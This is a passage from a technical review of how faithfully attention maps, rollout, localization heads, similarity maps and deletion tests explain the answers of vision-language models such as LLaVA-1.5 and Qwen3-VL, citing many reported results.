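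Jiang and colleagues then trained a new projector with an additional reward for similarity between an object's patches and its name. The overlap rose to 0.279 and the average cosine to 0.56. After the usual second stage of training, the model's accuracy at locating described objects also rose, from 56.2% to 66.0% on one standard test. Aligning patches with words may therefore help a model. But ordinary LLaVA-1.5 recognizes many objects even though its image tokens barely resemble the matching word vectors at the input, so low similarity there doesn't mean the model failed to recognize the object.

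Similarity maps from later layers look better. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) compare contextual embeddings, which are hidden states from the middle layers, instead of reading image tokens through the output layer. They use the cosine similarities to detect statements the image doesn't support and to draw what they describe as "highly precise" boxes around the evidence for an answer.

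*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern for words in generated text. When the named object was in the image, the similarity map had a compact peak, with an average similarity of about 0.37 in the early and middle layers. When the model had made the object up, the values were lower and scattered. The difference narrowed after about layer 25.

This test is useful because it includes words for which no region is correct. *Beyond the Global Scores* suggests that many invented objects come from language priors, the associations between words that the model has learned. The low similarity doesn't establish that cause, because if there is no bus in the photograph, no patch should closely resemble "bus", whatever made the model write the word.

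### Three attention heads that locate objects

Some of the best localization results come from using only a handful of attention heads. Kang and colleagues searched for heads whose attention consistently falls on the object a description refers to, which they call localization heads. They used 1,000 image-description pairs from RefCOCO, a dataset that matches phrases such as "third from right" to labelled objects.

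For every pair, the selection worked as follows:

1. Add up each head's attention from the last text token to the image, and discard heads whose average total is too low. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.24.
2. Turn each remaining map into bright and dark patches, using its mean value as the cutoff, and group adjacent bright patches into clusters.
3. Compute the spatial entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is cluster $i$'s share of all the bright patches. A single cluster gives 0 and two equal clusters give 0.69.
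4. Record the ten heads with the lowest entropy.

The localization heads are the three heads that appeared most often on this list. Their selection didn't use the labelled boxes, so their later agreement with the boxes isn't simply a result of choosing heads that agreed.

To locate an object in a new image, Kang and colleagues smoothed the three heads' maps, added them together and drew a box around the bright region. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box reaches 0.5. LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads produced a correct box for 86.5% of descriptions in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-7B, a similar model trained specifically to give object locations, scored 87.0%.

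Jiang and colleagues report 56.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same test when the model gives the location itself. The 30-point gap is only approximate because the setups differ, but it suggests that some heads hold better information about an object's location than the model puts into its answer. A good map from these heads may therefore overstate how well the model used the image in its answer.

The choice of heads strongly affected the score. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, choosing heads only by total attention to the image gave 23.9%, choosing only by entropy gave 31.3%, and combining the two gave 87.2%. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image, instead of using the same three throughout, lowered the score to 67.4%. In any one image, a head's attention can cluster tightly on the wrong object, but a head whose attention clusters tightly in hundreds of images is more likely to be following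 the text.

The heads' maps can also help explain errors. When LLaVA-1.5-13B had to find the third banana from the right, a localization head highlighted both the third and the fourth. This suggests that the model had trouble with position rather than with recognizing bananas. Confirming that any answer depends on such a head would require disabling it.

### Why rollout can bury these heads

Attention rollout averages all the heads in a layer, which can hide the few useful ones. Kang and colleagues found that an average of LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps looked sparse and noisy, even when individual heads clearly marked the object. When maps from the best three heads guided a separate segmentation model, overlap with the labelled outline was 74.2%. It was 74.1% with four heads and fell to 65.4% with five.

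LLaVA-1.5-7B's two highest-ranked localization heads are both in layer 14, where rollout would average them with 30 others.

Depth makes the problem worse. Rollout's half-and-half mixing keeps half of each token's weight in place at every layer. If the answer position also gives itself a tenth of its own attention, it keeps 55% of its weight per layer. Between the last layer and layer 14 there are 18 layers to trace back through, so the share still at the answer position by then is

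$$0.55^{18} \approx 0.00002.$$

The answer position's attention in layer 14 therefore contributes almost nothing directly to the rollout map. Some weight may still reach the object through other text tokens, but rollout depends mostly on what the answer position attended to in the last few layers. With a mixing weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, which is plausible if attention changes the hidden states only slightly, about 44% of layer 14's direct contribution would remain.

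Results by layer suggest that this emphasis on the final layers is a poor choice. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention with human-labelled evidence for questions about text in documents, receipts and photographs. They averaged attention across the heads in each layer but did not multiply the layers together. The table shows the AUROC for different choices of layer.

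| Layers used | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| First half | 0.682 | 0.594 | 0.513 | 0.565 | 0.554 |
| Second half | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.676 | 0.659 | 0.681 |
| Last layer only | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.582 |
| Best tenth, with noise removal | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.812 |

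In Gemma 3 4B, the last layer was hardly better than chance, while the best layers reached 0.80. Head averaging can therefore preserve the evidence if the right layers are used. But Liu and colleagues chose those layers by their agreement with labels on about 100 examples, and they replaced isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours. Both steps contribute to the advantage of the last row.

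These figures are for averages across layers, so they don't measure rollout's accuracy. They do show that the layers with the most useful attention are often not the ones that half-and-half mixing weights most heavily.

### Attention sharpness and correct answers

Another kind of evaluation compares the map with whether the answer was correct, rather than with a labelled region. Many users assume that a tight bright spot means a trustworthy answer and a scattered map means a guess. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe.

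One study averaged attention over heads and answer tokens in each layer, then measured how spread out the attention was and how many separate clusters it formed. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the spread. Of these questions, 1,000 were about whether an object was present, 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended.

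Neither sharpness measure accounts for where a cluster is, so a tight cluster on the wrong vehicle still counts as sharp. Some questions also have no correct region. "Is there a dog?" has no region to mark if the photograph contains no dog, and "Is this a rainy day?" may depend on the whole scene.

Mann and colleagues found such differences in individual answers from LLaVA. In about 15 of 100 failures, attention formed one tight cluster on the relevant object. For example, the model might attend to a chair and then answer "No" to "Is there a chair?" In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene. Such cases can cancel out when all questions are pooled, so a correlation of zero doesn't rule out a relationship for a particular type of question.

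Averaging the heads may also have hidden useful information, for the same reasons as in rollout. The researchers tried selecting heads by their contribution to the output, but attention features then explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma (a weak correlation of about 0.28) and less than 1% for the other two models. A neural network trained on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information that their sharpness doesn't capture.

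The same researchers also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, and they concluded that attention was causally necessary even though its shape didn't predict correctness. The experiment shows that the masked patches mattered as a group. But the paper reports no comparison with masking a random 30%, and masking almost a third of any photograph could lower accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much better attention was than chance at finding the important patches.

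### What a hidden-state probe adds

Hidden states predicted correctness much better than attention did. Mann and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

from a hidden state $h$. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC on the questions about whether an object was present.

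| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

These figures come from a probe, which learns its direction $w$ from labelled answers and returns one number for the whole answer, whereas a hidden-state similarity map uses no labels and returns one value per patch. The probe shows that a hidden state contains information about whether the answer is right, but not where in the image that information came from. Its success is therefore not evidence that the cosine between "bus" and a patch is meaningful.

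The probe's advantage also depended on the model and the task. It beat the model's own confidence in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, confidence scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper by largely the same team. It uses the same three models and reports the same correlations and masking results, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The two papers differ in places. For example, PaliGemma's probe scores 0.834 on the open-ended questions in one and 0.738 in the other. The paper that reports 0.738 lists the same scores for the open-ended questions as for the object questions in all three models.

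### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

Sharpness doesn't measure where attention falls, so a better test is whether models attend to the right region when they answer correctly and miss it when they don't. Liu and colleagues compared attention to the labelled evidence with attention to the rest of the image, separating questions the model answered correctly from those it didn't. In the deeper layers, the evidence received more attention per token in both groups. They use "seeing but not believing" to describe a model attending to the evidence but still answering incorrectly.

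In one of their examples, about a Logitech product, the model attended to the relevant part of the image but answered "nano receiver", a term that often occurs alongside the brand name. A map with high localization would be misleading for this kind of error, because it would highlight the text that contains the right answer even though the wrong answer probably came from an association between words.

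"Seeing" may overstate what the model does in some of these cases. High attention to a phone number shows that the model read from tokens at that position, but those tokens may not contain the digits clearly enough to copy. Printed text may also attract attention regardless of the question. Comparing attention to the same region under two different questions would help separate attention to the evidence from attention to text in general.

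To test whether the models could make better use of the evidence, Liu and colleagues darkened the low-attention parts of the image to half their original brightness and asked the question again. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 6.5 for the 32B version, 4.6 for Gemma 3 4B and 6.0 for Gemma 3 27B. So in some cases the models could read the evidence but had not used it properly the first time.

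The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, is weaker evidence about that model's own attention. Extracting its attention caused memory problems, so the researchers highlighted its images with maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The gain therefore shows that the highlighted regions were useful for the task, but not what LLaVA-NeXT had relied on.

Attention alone also fails to separate real objects from ones the model invents. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that both receive equally strong visual attention in the middle and late layers. Decoding the hidden states of the high-attention patches with the logit lens did separate them, because patches for real objects decoded to the object's name and patches for invented objects did not.

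*Same Attention, Different Truths* also distinguishes two causes of invented objects. Sometimes the model mistakes a region for something similar, and masking that region removes the error. In other cases, the invented object is one that usually appears alongside objects in the scene, and the model still names it after the region it first attended to is masked. An attention map can be equally bright in both cases, even though the answer depended on the bright region only in the first.

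## Deleting the image regions a map names

A deletion test removes the part of the image that a map ranks highest and asks the model the same question again. Suppose a map is bright on the bus in the street photograph. If the model still answers "Red" after a grey box replaces the bus, the answer didn't depend on that region alone. Comparing the map with labelled regions can't show this, because it doesn't measure how removing a region affects the model's output.

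### How deletion and insertion tests work

The simplest version deletes a fixed area and counts how often a correct answer changes. A longer version deletes regions one after another, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. The deletion score is the average of these probabilities. A good map gets a low score because the probability falls early. An insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds the regions in the same order, so a good map gets a high score.

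In an invented example, a photograph has four regions: the front of a bus, its side, the road and the sky. The model gives "Red" a probability of 0.9 if either part of the bus is visible and 0.3 if neither is, since many buses are red. A map that ranks the regions in the order listed has deletion probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which average to a deletion score of 0.54. Its insertion score is 0.78. Reversing the ranking swaps the two scores, to 0.78 for deletion and 0.54 for insertion.

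Insertion minus deletion is therefore 0.24 for the good map and −0.24 for the bad one. The chance level is zero, the average for random rankings, because random deletion and random insertion both leave a random set of regions in the image.

Deleting a large enough area anywhere in a photograph will change some answers, so a test that deletes only a fixed area needs a control that deletes an equal area chosen at random. Mann and colleagues masked the most-attended 30% of patches but report no such control.

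The choice of random control also affects the comparison. In *AnswerMap*, deleting random cells changed 8.2% of answers to questions about text in photographs, but only 3.3% when the cells also had to avoid every region that any of the maps had chosen. The second control is too easy to beat because it avoids most of the places likely to affect the answer.

### Grey boxes, blur and redundancy

A photograph with grey boxes in it looks unlike most images in a model's training data, so the answer may change because of the boxes rather than what they cover. For this reason, *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) replaces patches with heavily blurred versions. But blur preserves colour, so blurring a red bus may leave the answer "Red" unchanged even if that answer depended entirely on the bus.

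Grey boxes and blur gave results within 1.3 percentage points of each other for every map on *AnswerMap*'s questions about text, since both make text unreadable.

Deleting part of the evidence can also harm an answer more than deleting the whole image. *AnswerMap* deleted the whole image to find questions that the model could still answer correctly without it. For those questions, deleting only the eight cells that the paper's own map ranked highest changed 22.0% of answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. A model with no image may fall back on a common answer that happens to be right, while a model that sees half a sign may read the wrong word. A changed answer therefore shows that the region influenced the model, but not that the model needed it.

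Redundancy causes the opposite error. In the four-region photograph, deleting the front of the bus alone changes nothing, because its side is still visible. The question can also create redundancy. Ky and colleagues show examples where deleting exactly what a person had labelled, such as a tennis racket, barely lowered the model's confidence.

In the extreme case, the model can answer with certainty from the question alone. Every map, including a random one, then gets a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible. A weak deletion effect therefore doesn't prove that a map is wrong.

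### Rollout and its rivals on the same questions

*AnswerMap* compares attention rollout directly with several other kinds of map. It also introduces a method of the same name, which needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip by itself and asks whether the strip contains what the user's query describes. If $p_i^{\text{row}}$ and $p_j^{\text{col}}$ are the probabilities of "yes" for a row and a column, the value of the cell where they cross is

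$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

This takes 16 runs of the model. Occlusion, an older method that covers one cell at a time and measures the change in the output, takes 65 runs on the same grid.

The multiplication has a known flaw. If one bus is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get a "yes", so the map also highlights the empty top-right and bottom-left corners.

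The main tests used Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers pooled each map into an 8 by 8 grid, greyed out the image under the eight highest cells (12.5% of its area), and repeated the questions the model had answered correctly. TextVQA asks about text in photographs, and GQA asks about objects and their relationships. The table also gives the AUROC from a separate pointing test, where chance is 0.5.

| Map | TextVQA answers changed (%) | GQA answers changed (%) | Pointing AUROC |
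|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 | 0.824 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 0.649 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 | 0.656 |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2 | 8.8 | 0.693 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.380 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 | 0.464 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 0.457 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 | 0.486 |

Rollout was hardly better than chance. Deleting the region it picked changed about five more TextVQA answers, out of at most 400, than deleting a random region, and on GQA it changed slightly fewer. Deleting the region picked by a single layer's attention changed about twice as many TextVQA answers as rollout did. Multiplying the layers together therefore lost information that even the last layer's attention contained.

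Gradient-weighted relevance uses the same attention weights as rollout but multiplies them by their estimated effect on the answer. Deleting the image regions it identified changed almost four times as many TextVQA answers as deleting those identified by rollout. This suggests that the attention weights contain information about what the answer depended on, but that rollout doesn't extract it.

Token Activation Map explains the model's generated answer, so it uses information that the other maps in the table don't. It did much worse on GQA, where many questions have yes-or-no answers. Excluding those questions raised its GQA rate from 8.8% to 13.9%. This is plausible because the method scores patches against the answer word, and "yes" and "no" don't name anything visible in an image.

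AnswerMap beat occlusion by 4.6 points on this model but by less than one point on each of three others (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and InternVL3.5-8B). Its main advantage over occlusion is therefore speed. The deletion results for those three models cover only AnswerMap, occlusion and the random region, so rollout's poor result comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model.

The comparison also left out the fixed localization heads that Kang and colleagues identified. *AnswerMap* tested only the weaker version, which chooses heads separately for each image, and it did no better than random.

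A high deletion score doesn't mean that a map describes the model's internal computation. AnswerMap runs the model on 16 new questions and doesn't examine how it processed the original one. A separate text detector might find the right sign equally well, and deleting the sign would change the answer just as often. A map with a high score can still show which regions the answer depended on, but not how the model used them.

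Rollout doesn't have a clear speed advantage either. On Qwen3-VL-4B, one map took 0.59 seconds with rollout, 0.41 with AnswerMap and 0.07 with attention from the best layer. On the 30-billion-parameter model, rollout took 1.15 seconds and AnswerMap 1.25.

### Comparing maps with the model's own pointing

For the pointing test, *AnswerMap* gave Qwen3-VL-4B a description of an object, asked for the object's coordinates, and checked whether the cell containing the model's point had a higher value than other cells. Rollout's AUROC was 0.457 and 0.475 on two sets of object descriptions and 0.543 on descriptions of oddities in photographs, all near chance.

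Rollout also did worse than always guessing the centre of the image. The average position of its weight was 0.292 of the image's diagonal from the model's point, compared with 0.189 for the centre. A map that puts most of its weight near one edge, whatever the question, would give a result like this. The causal mask's bias towards early tokens could produce such a map, although the distance alone doesn't show which edge the weight is near.

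Oddly, the "best" attention layer had a lower AUROC than the last layer. It did better on the correlation between the average position of the map's weight and the coordinates of the model's point (0.224, against −0.036 for the last layer).

AnswerMap's lead also depends on the measure. Gradient-weighted relevance had a correlation of 0.706, slightly above the 0.665 for standard AnswerMap. Its correlation fell to 0.048 when it was computed from only the model's last block, so combining layers was essential in this case.

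The test treats the model's own point as the object's correct location. This is reasonable for Qwen3-VL-4B on ordinary object descriptions, where 94.5% of its points fell inside the labelled object, but it would be a poor assumption for Lingshu-7B, a medical model whose points were right only 46.7% of the time. The test may also favour AnswerMap, since asking whether an object is in a strip is similar to asking where the object is. The researchers were testing their own method, and an independent group might have chosen different tests.

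Attention did work on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best layer scored 0.634, well above chance, although the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 0.380. Results from one model therefore don't reliably predict results for others, even in the same family.

The number of strips greatly affected pointing. For 296 object descriptions, the table shows how many standard deviations the map's value at the model's point lies above the map's average.

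| AnswerMap grid | Runs of the model | Score at the model's point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 by 4 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 6 by 6 | 12 | 1.46 |
| 8 by 8 | 16 | 1.14 |
| 17 by 17 | 34 | 1.11 |
| 40 by 40 | 80 | 0.22 |
| 3 by 3 and 5 by 5, multiplied | 16 | 1.50 |

Wide strips locate an object only roughly, while very thin ones show too little of it to recognize. Multiplying a 3 by 3 map by a 5 by 5 map helps because their boundaries fall in different places. The combined map lost this advantage in the deletion test because it selected nearly the same cells as the 8 by 8 map. Deleting the cells chosen by the combined map changed 52.3% of TextVQA answers, and deleting those chosen by the 8 by 8 map changed 53.4%.

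### Removing pixels from the top and the bottom of the ranking

Further evidence on rollout comes from Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*. Their own method combines gradients from every layer and gives more weight to heads that respond to the image. To test it, they replaced between 0 and 90% of an image's pixels with an average colour and measured the perplexity of the correct answer,

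$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t)\right),$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of the answer's $t$-th token. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of the correct answer and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. Removing important pixels first should make it rise quickly, and removing unimportant ones first should leave it low.

Rollout did worst of nine methods on BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA-1.5 with a different language model, when the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first. It scored 6.13 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 11.47 for raw attention and 18.10 for DEX-AR. As in *AnswerMap*, rollout did much worse than the raw attention it is computed from.

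But when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, rollout scored 3.12, the second-best result after DEX-AR's 2.48. Removing pixels from the top of its ranking did about twice as much damage as removing them from the bottom, so the ranking was better than random on this model. On PaliGemma, the two rollout scores were much closer, at 1.68 and 1.49.

The sizes of these differences should be interpreted with some caution. The formula that Bousselham and colleagues print takes the exponential of each perplexity before dividing by the value for the intact image. A rise from 2 to 5 would normally be a ratio of 2.5, but under this formula it becomes $e^{5-2}$, or about 20, so a few photographs with large changes could dominate the average. The comparison also lacks a random ranking and a perturbation result for rollout on LLaVA-1.5.

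On the general questions in VQAv2, the deletions had almost no effect to measure. The score is the area under a curve that starts at a height of 1 and spans 0 to 0.9 on the horizontal axis, so deletions with no effect would score 0.9. With the highest-ranked pixels removed first, PaliGemma scored 0.90 with rollout, 0.94 with raw attention and 0.95 with DEX-AR. Many of these answers may have been predictable from the question alone.

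### Searching for the regions that matter most

A map that scores well in a deletion test may still be far from the best possible ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, give an idea of how much room there is. Their method, EAGLE, divides an image into about 64 irregular regions and searches for a good order by trial. At each step, it adds the region that most increases

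$$p(y \mid S) + \bigl(1 - p(y \mid V \setminus S)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set of regions chosen so far and $V \setminus S$ is the rest of the image. The first term rewards regions that are sufficient for the answer, and the second rewards regions that are necessary for it.

These are nearly the same quantities that insertion and deletion tests measure, so EAGLE's high scores mainly show that its search works. The scores are a useful benchmark for maps that take less compute. The table gives scores for words that name objects in captions. A random ranking would average zero in the last column.

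| Model | Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Token Activation Map | 0.386 | 0.416 | −0.030 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Token Activation Map | 0.577 | 0.317 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 0.598 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Token Activation Map | 0.632 | 0.352 | 0.280 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | EAGLE | 0.862 | 0.171 | 0.692 |

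Token Activation Map captured a good part of what the search found on the two newer models, but on LLaVA-1.5 it was no better than a random ranking. The comparison didn't include rollout.

Ordering 64 regions takes 2,080 runs of the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took more than seven minutes to produce one explanation, while Token Activation Map took about five seconds. Using fewer regions saves time. With 36 regions instead of 64, EAGLE's deletion score on captions stayed at 0.46, and its insertion score fell only from 0.70 to 0.69.

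Chen and colleagues also ran the search with only one term of the formula. When they left out the term for necessary regions, the insertion score hardly changed, but the deletion score worsened from 0.46 to 0.53. So the smallest set of regions that supports an answer isn't always the set whose removal destroys the answer, and a single heatmap can't rank both perfectly.

Averaging over every word in an answer can hide the effect of a deletion. On a set of visual questions, EAGLE's deletion score for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.75 over whole answers, because the model could predict many words from grammar and context. The score fell to 0.50 for the words whose scores changed noticeably when the entire image was removed. A deletion test should therefore focus on the words that depend on the image.

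### Deleting the source of a wrong answer

Deletion can also help explain why a model wrongly answers that an object is present. In *AnswerMap*, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 4,006 times that a named object was present, and 223 of those answers were wrong. Deleting the region that AnswerMap ranked highest reversed 41.0% of the correct answers and 69.5% of the wrong ones. Deleting a random region reversed only 1.4% and 11.2%, respectively.

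Most of the wrong answers therefore depended on a particular part of the image, not just on an association between words. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork, but recognized it after the researchers deleted the head of the fork. The deleted region explains the error in both cases, but in the second it covers the fork rather than the spoon, so a localization test would score it as a miss.

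Showing a region more clearly, the reverse of deleting it, had a smaller effect. *AnswerMap* added a close-up of the highest-ranked region to the model's input, and TextVQA accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%. The close-up corrected half of the 42 wrong answers, but a close-up of a random region corrected 38% of them. The net gain was small because the map's close-up also made 4% of the right answers wrong.

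### Where rollout does better

The strongest results for rollout come from Ky and colleagues, who compared eight methods and a random ranking on three models. They were worried about answers that don't need the image, so they designed a score for regions and words that matter only in combination. At each step, they delete the highest-ranked patches, the highest-ranked words in the question, or both, and compute

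$$s = f_{\text{both deleted}} - f_{\text{patches deleted}} - f_{\text{words deleted}} + f_{\text{nothing deleted}},$$

where $f$ is the probability of the original answer. They calculate a similar value for insertion and average the two over all steps.

Suppose the probability is 0.9 with everything intact and 0.3 when the patches, the words or both are deleted. Then $s = 0.3 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6$, because the answer depends on having the patches and the words together. If the words alone are enough, deleting the patches leaves the probability at 0.9, and $s$ drops to 0.

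Rollout averaged 0.101 on this score, Token Activation Map 0.081 and the random ranking 0.073. After adjusting for differences between models, datasets and questions, Ky and colleagues put rollout 0.028 above random. AttnLRP, which traces the answer's score backwards through the layers using a separate rule for each type of operation, was 0.029 above random. Token Activation Map and another method designed for vision-language models were only 0.008 above. Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful. The differences are statistically clear but small on a probability scale.

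The score also depends on how well a method ranks the words in the question, so it doesn't measure the image heatmap alone. The image-only results are more relevant here, and the table gives them as insertion minus deletion with the question left intact. RePOPE has questions about whether an object is present, while MMStar and CVBench use multiple-choice questions.

| Map | LLaVA-1.5, RePOPE | LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | LLaVA-1.5, CVBench | InternVL, RePOPE | InternVL, MMStar | InternVL, CVBench |
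|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.141 | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.158 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.110 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| AttnLRP | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.133 |
| Token Activation Map | −0.076 | −0.051 | 0.022 | −0.033 | 0.067 | −0.054 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 | −0.004 | −0.005 | 0.003 |

Rollout scored well above chance in all six columns, and in five of them it scored highest of the methods shown. A gradient method that isn't in the table scored slightly higher on CVBench with both models. AttnLRP, which led on the combined score, did much worse here, probably because its strength was in ranking words.

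The third model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is missing from the table because every method scored within 0.01 of zero on all three datasets, and the random ranking did no worse than the others. The test evidently couldn't distinguish good maps from bad ones on that model, though the reason is unclear.

These results conflict with the near-chance score for rollout in *AnswerMap*. The two papers share no model and use different questions and deletion methods, and one measures probabilities while the other measures changed answers. Rollout may suit LLaVA-1.5 and the small InternVL model better than Qwen3-VL-4B, but these experiments alone can't establish that. It is also unclear which InternVL model was used, because the paper that tested it names InternVL-3.5 in the main text but lists an InternVL2 checkpoint in the appendix.

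Token Activation Map was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed for words that describe something visible, while Ky and colleagues used each method to explain an answer such as "Yes" or "B". It did far better on the newer models when Chen and colleagues tested it on object names. It did poorly on LLaVA-1.5 in both papers.

Results also vary widely between questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, rollout's mean of 0.141 has a standard deviation of 0.270, so its ranking was probably no better than random for many images. In one example, the question was whether a photograph showed a person. The person was at the far right of a boat, but rollout highlighted machinery in the foreground.

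*Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of variation. According to *AnswerMap*, the study found that the faithfulness of attention depends on the input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. This is expected when an image contains redundant evidence. A user therefore can't tell from a good average score whether a particular map can be trusted.

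### Similarity maps remain untested

None of these deletion studies tests a plain cosine-similarity map of hidden states. Token Activation Map is the most similar method, but its scores range from below chance on LLaVA-1.5 to well above chance on newer models, so they are a poor guide to how a cosine-similarity map would perform.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could compute the cosine map for each question, delete the image regions at its eight highest cells, and compare how often the answer changes with how often it changes after deleting regions chosen by rollout or at random. They would need to choose the text token and layer beforehand, using separate examples, so that a good score couldn't come from trying many combinations.

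## Attention on tokens the answer does not need

In *AnswerMap*'s deletion tests, removing the region that rollout ranked highest changed only slightly more answers than removing a random region. One possible reason is attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention regardless of the question. They can be the brightest spots on a map even when they show only sky.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

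Because attention weights add up to 1, a head that responds to vehicles still has to put its attention somewhere when the photograph contains none. If it spread its weight evenly over 600 tokens, it would add a mixture of 600 value vectors to the hidden state. It can avoid this if one token has a key that suits almost any query and a value vector close to zero. When that token's score is 8 higher than each of the other 599, its weight is

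$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 599} \approx 0.83,$$

and the head adds very little to the hidden state.

In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation, which they take from earlier work on text models. They write that once a token has gathered enough context, it puts its remaining attention on unimportant tokens. In text, these are often the start-of-sequence marker or punctuation marks.

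### Finding and removing visual sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), whose group also identified localization heads, studied sinks among image tokens in *See What You Are Told*. They noticed that some patches received high attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". The hidden states of these patches had extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096. Extreme values also appear in these two coordinates for the start token and in the text model from which LLaVA-1.5 descends.

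To detect sinks, they compare the larger of these values with the typical size of a coordinate:

$$\phi(h) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|h[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{k} h[k]^2}}.$$

A token counts as a sink in a layer if its $\phi$ is at least 20. In one example, the start token and an irrelevant patch had $\phi$ values above 50, and a relevant patch had a value of 5.8. Visual sinks appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

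Kang and colleagues then blocked all attention from text tokens to visual sinks and tested the model on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present. Performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a clear drop. They also found that sinks added much shorter vectors to the text tokens' hidden states than other image tokens did.

The random control is not a fully even comparison, as they acknowledge, because it picks new tokens in every layer while the sinks stay mostly the same. Eight random tokens in each of 30 layers would affect about 200 of the 576 patches at least once. The blocking also leaves an indirect route open, since other image tokens can still attend to the sinks and pass on information from them.

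Their next step was to give the sinks' attention to other patches:

1. Discard heads that put less than 0.2 of their attention on the image.
2. Of the rest, keep heads in which a large enough share of the image attention falls on patches that aren't sinks. The minimum share was 0.8 for general questions.
3. In these heads, take 60% of the attention from every sink, including text sinks.
4. Divide it among the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already have.

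Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the start token, 0.05 on a visual sink, 0.25 on ordinary patches and 0.2 on other text. Ordinary patches receive 0.25 of the 0.30 on image tokens, a share of 0.83, so the head qualifies. Moving 0.33 from the two sinks to the ordinary patches raises the patches' total from 0.25 to 0.58. The attention on each ordinary patch grows by the same factor, so their ranking within that head stays the same.

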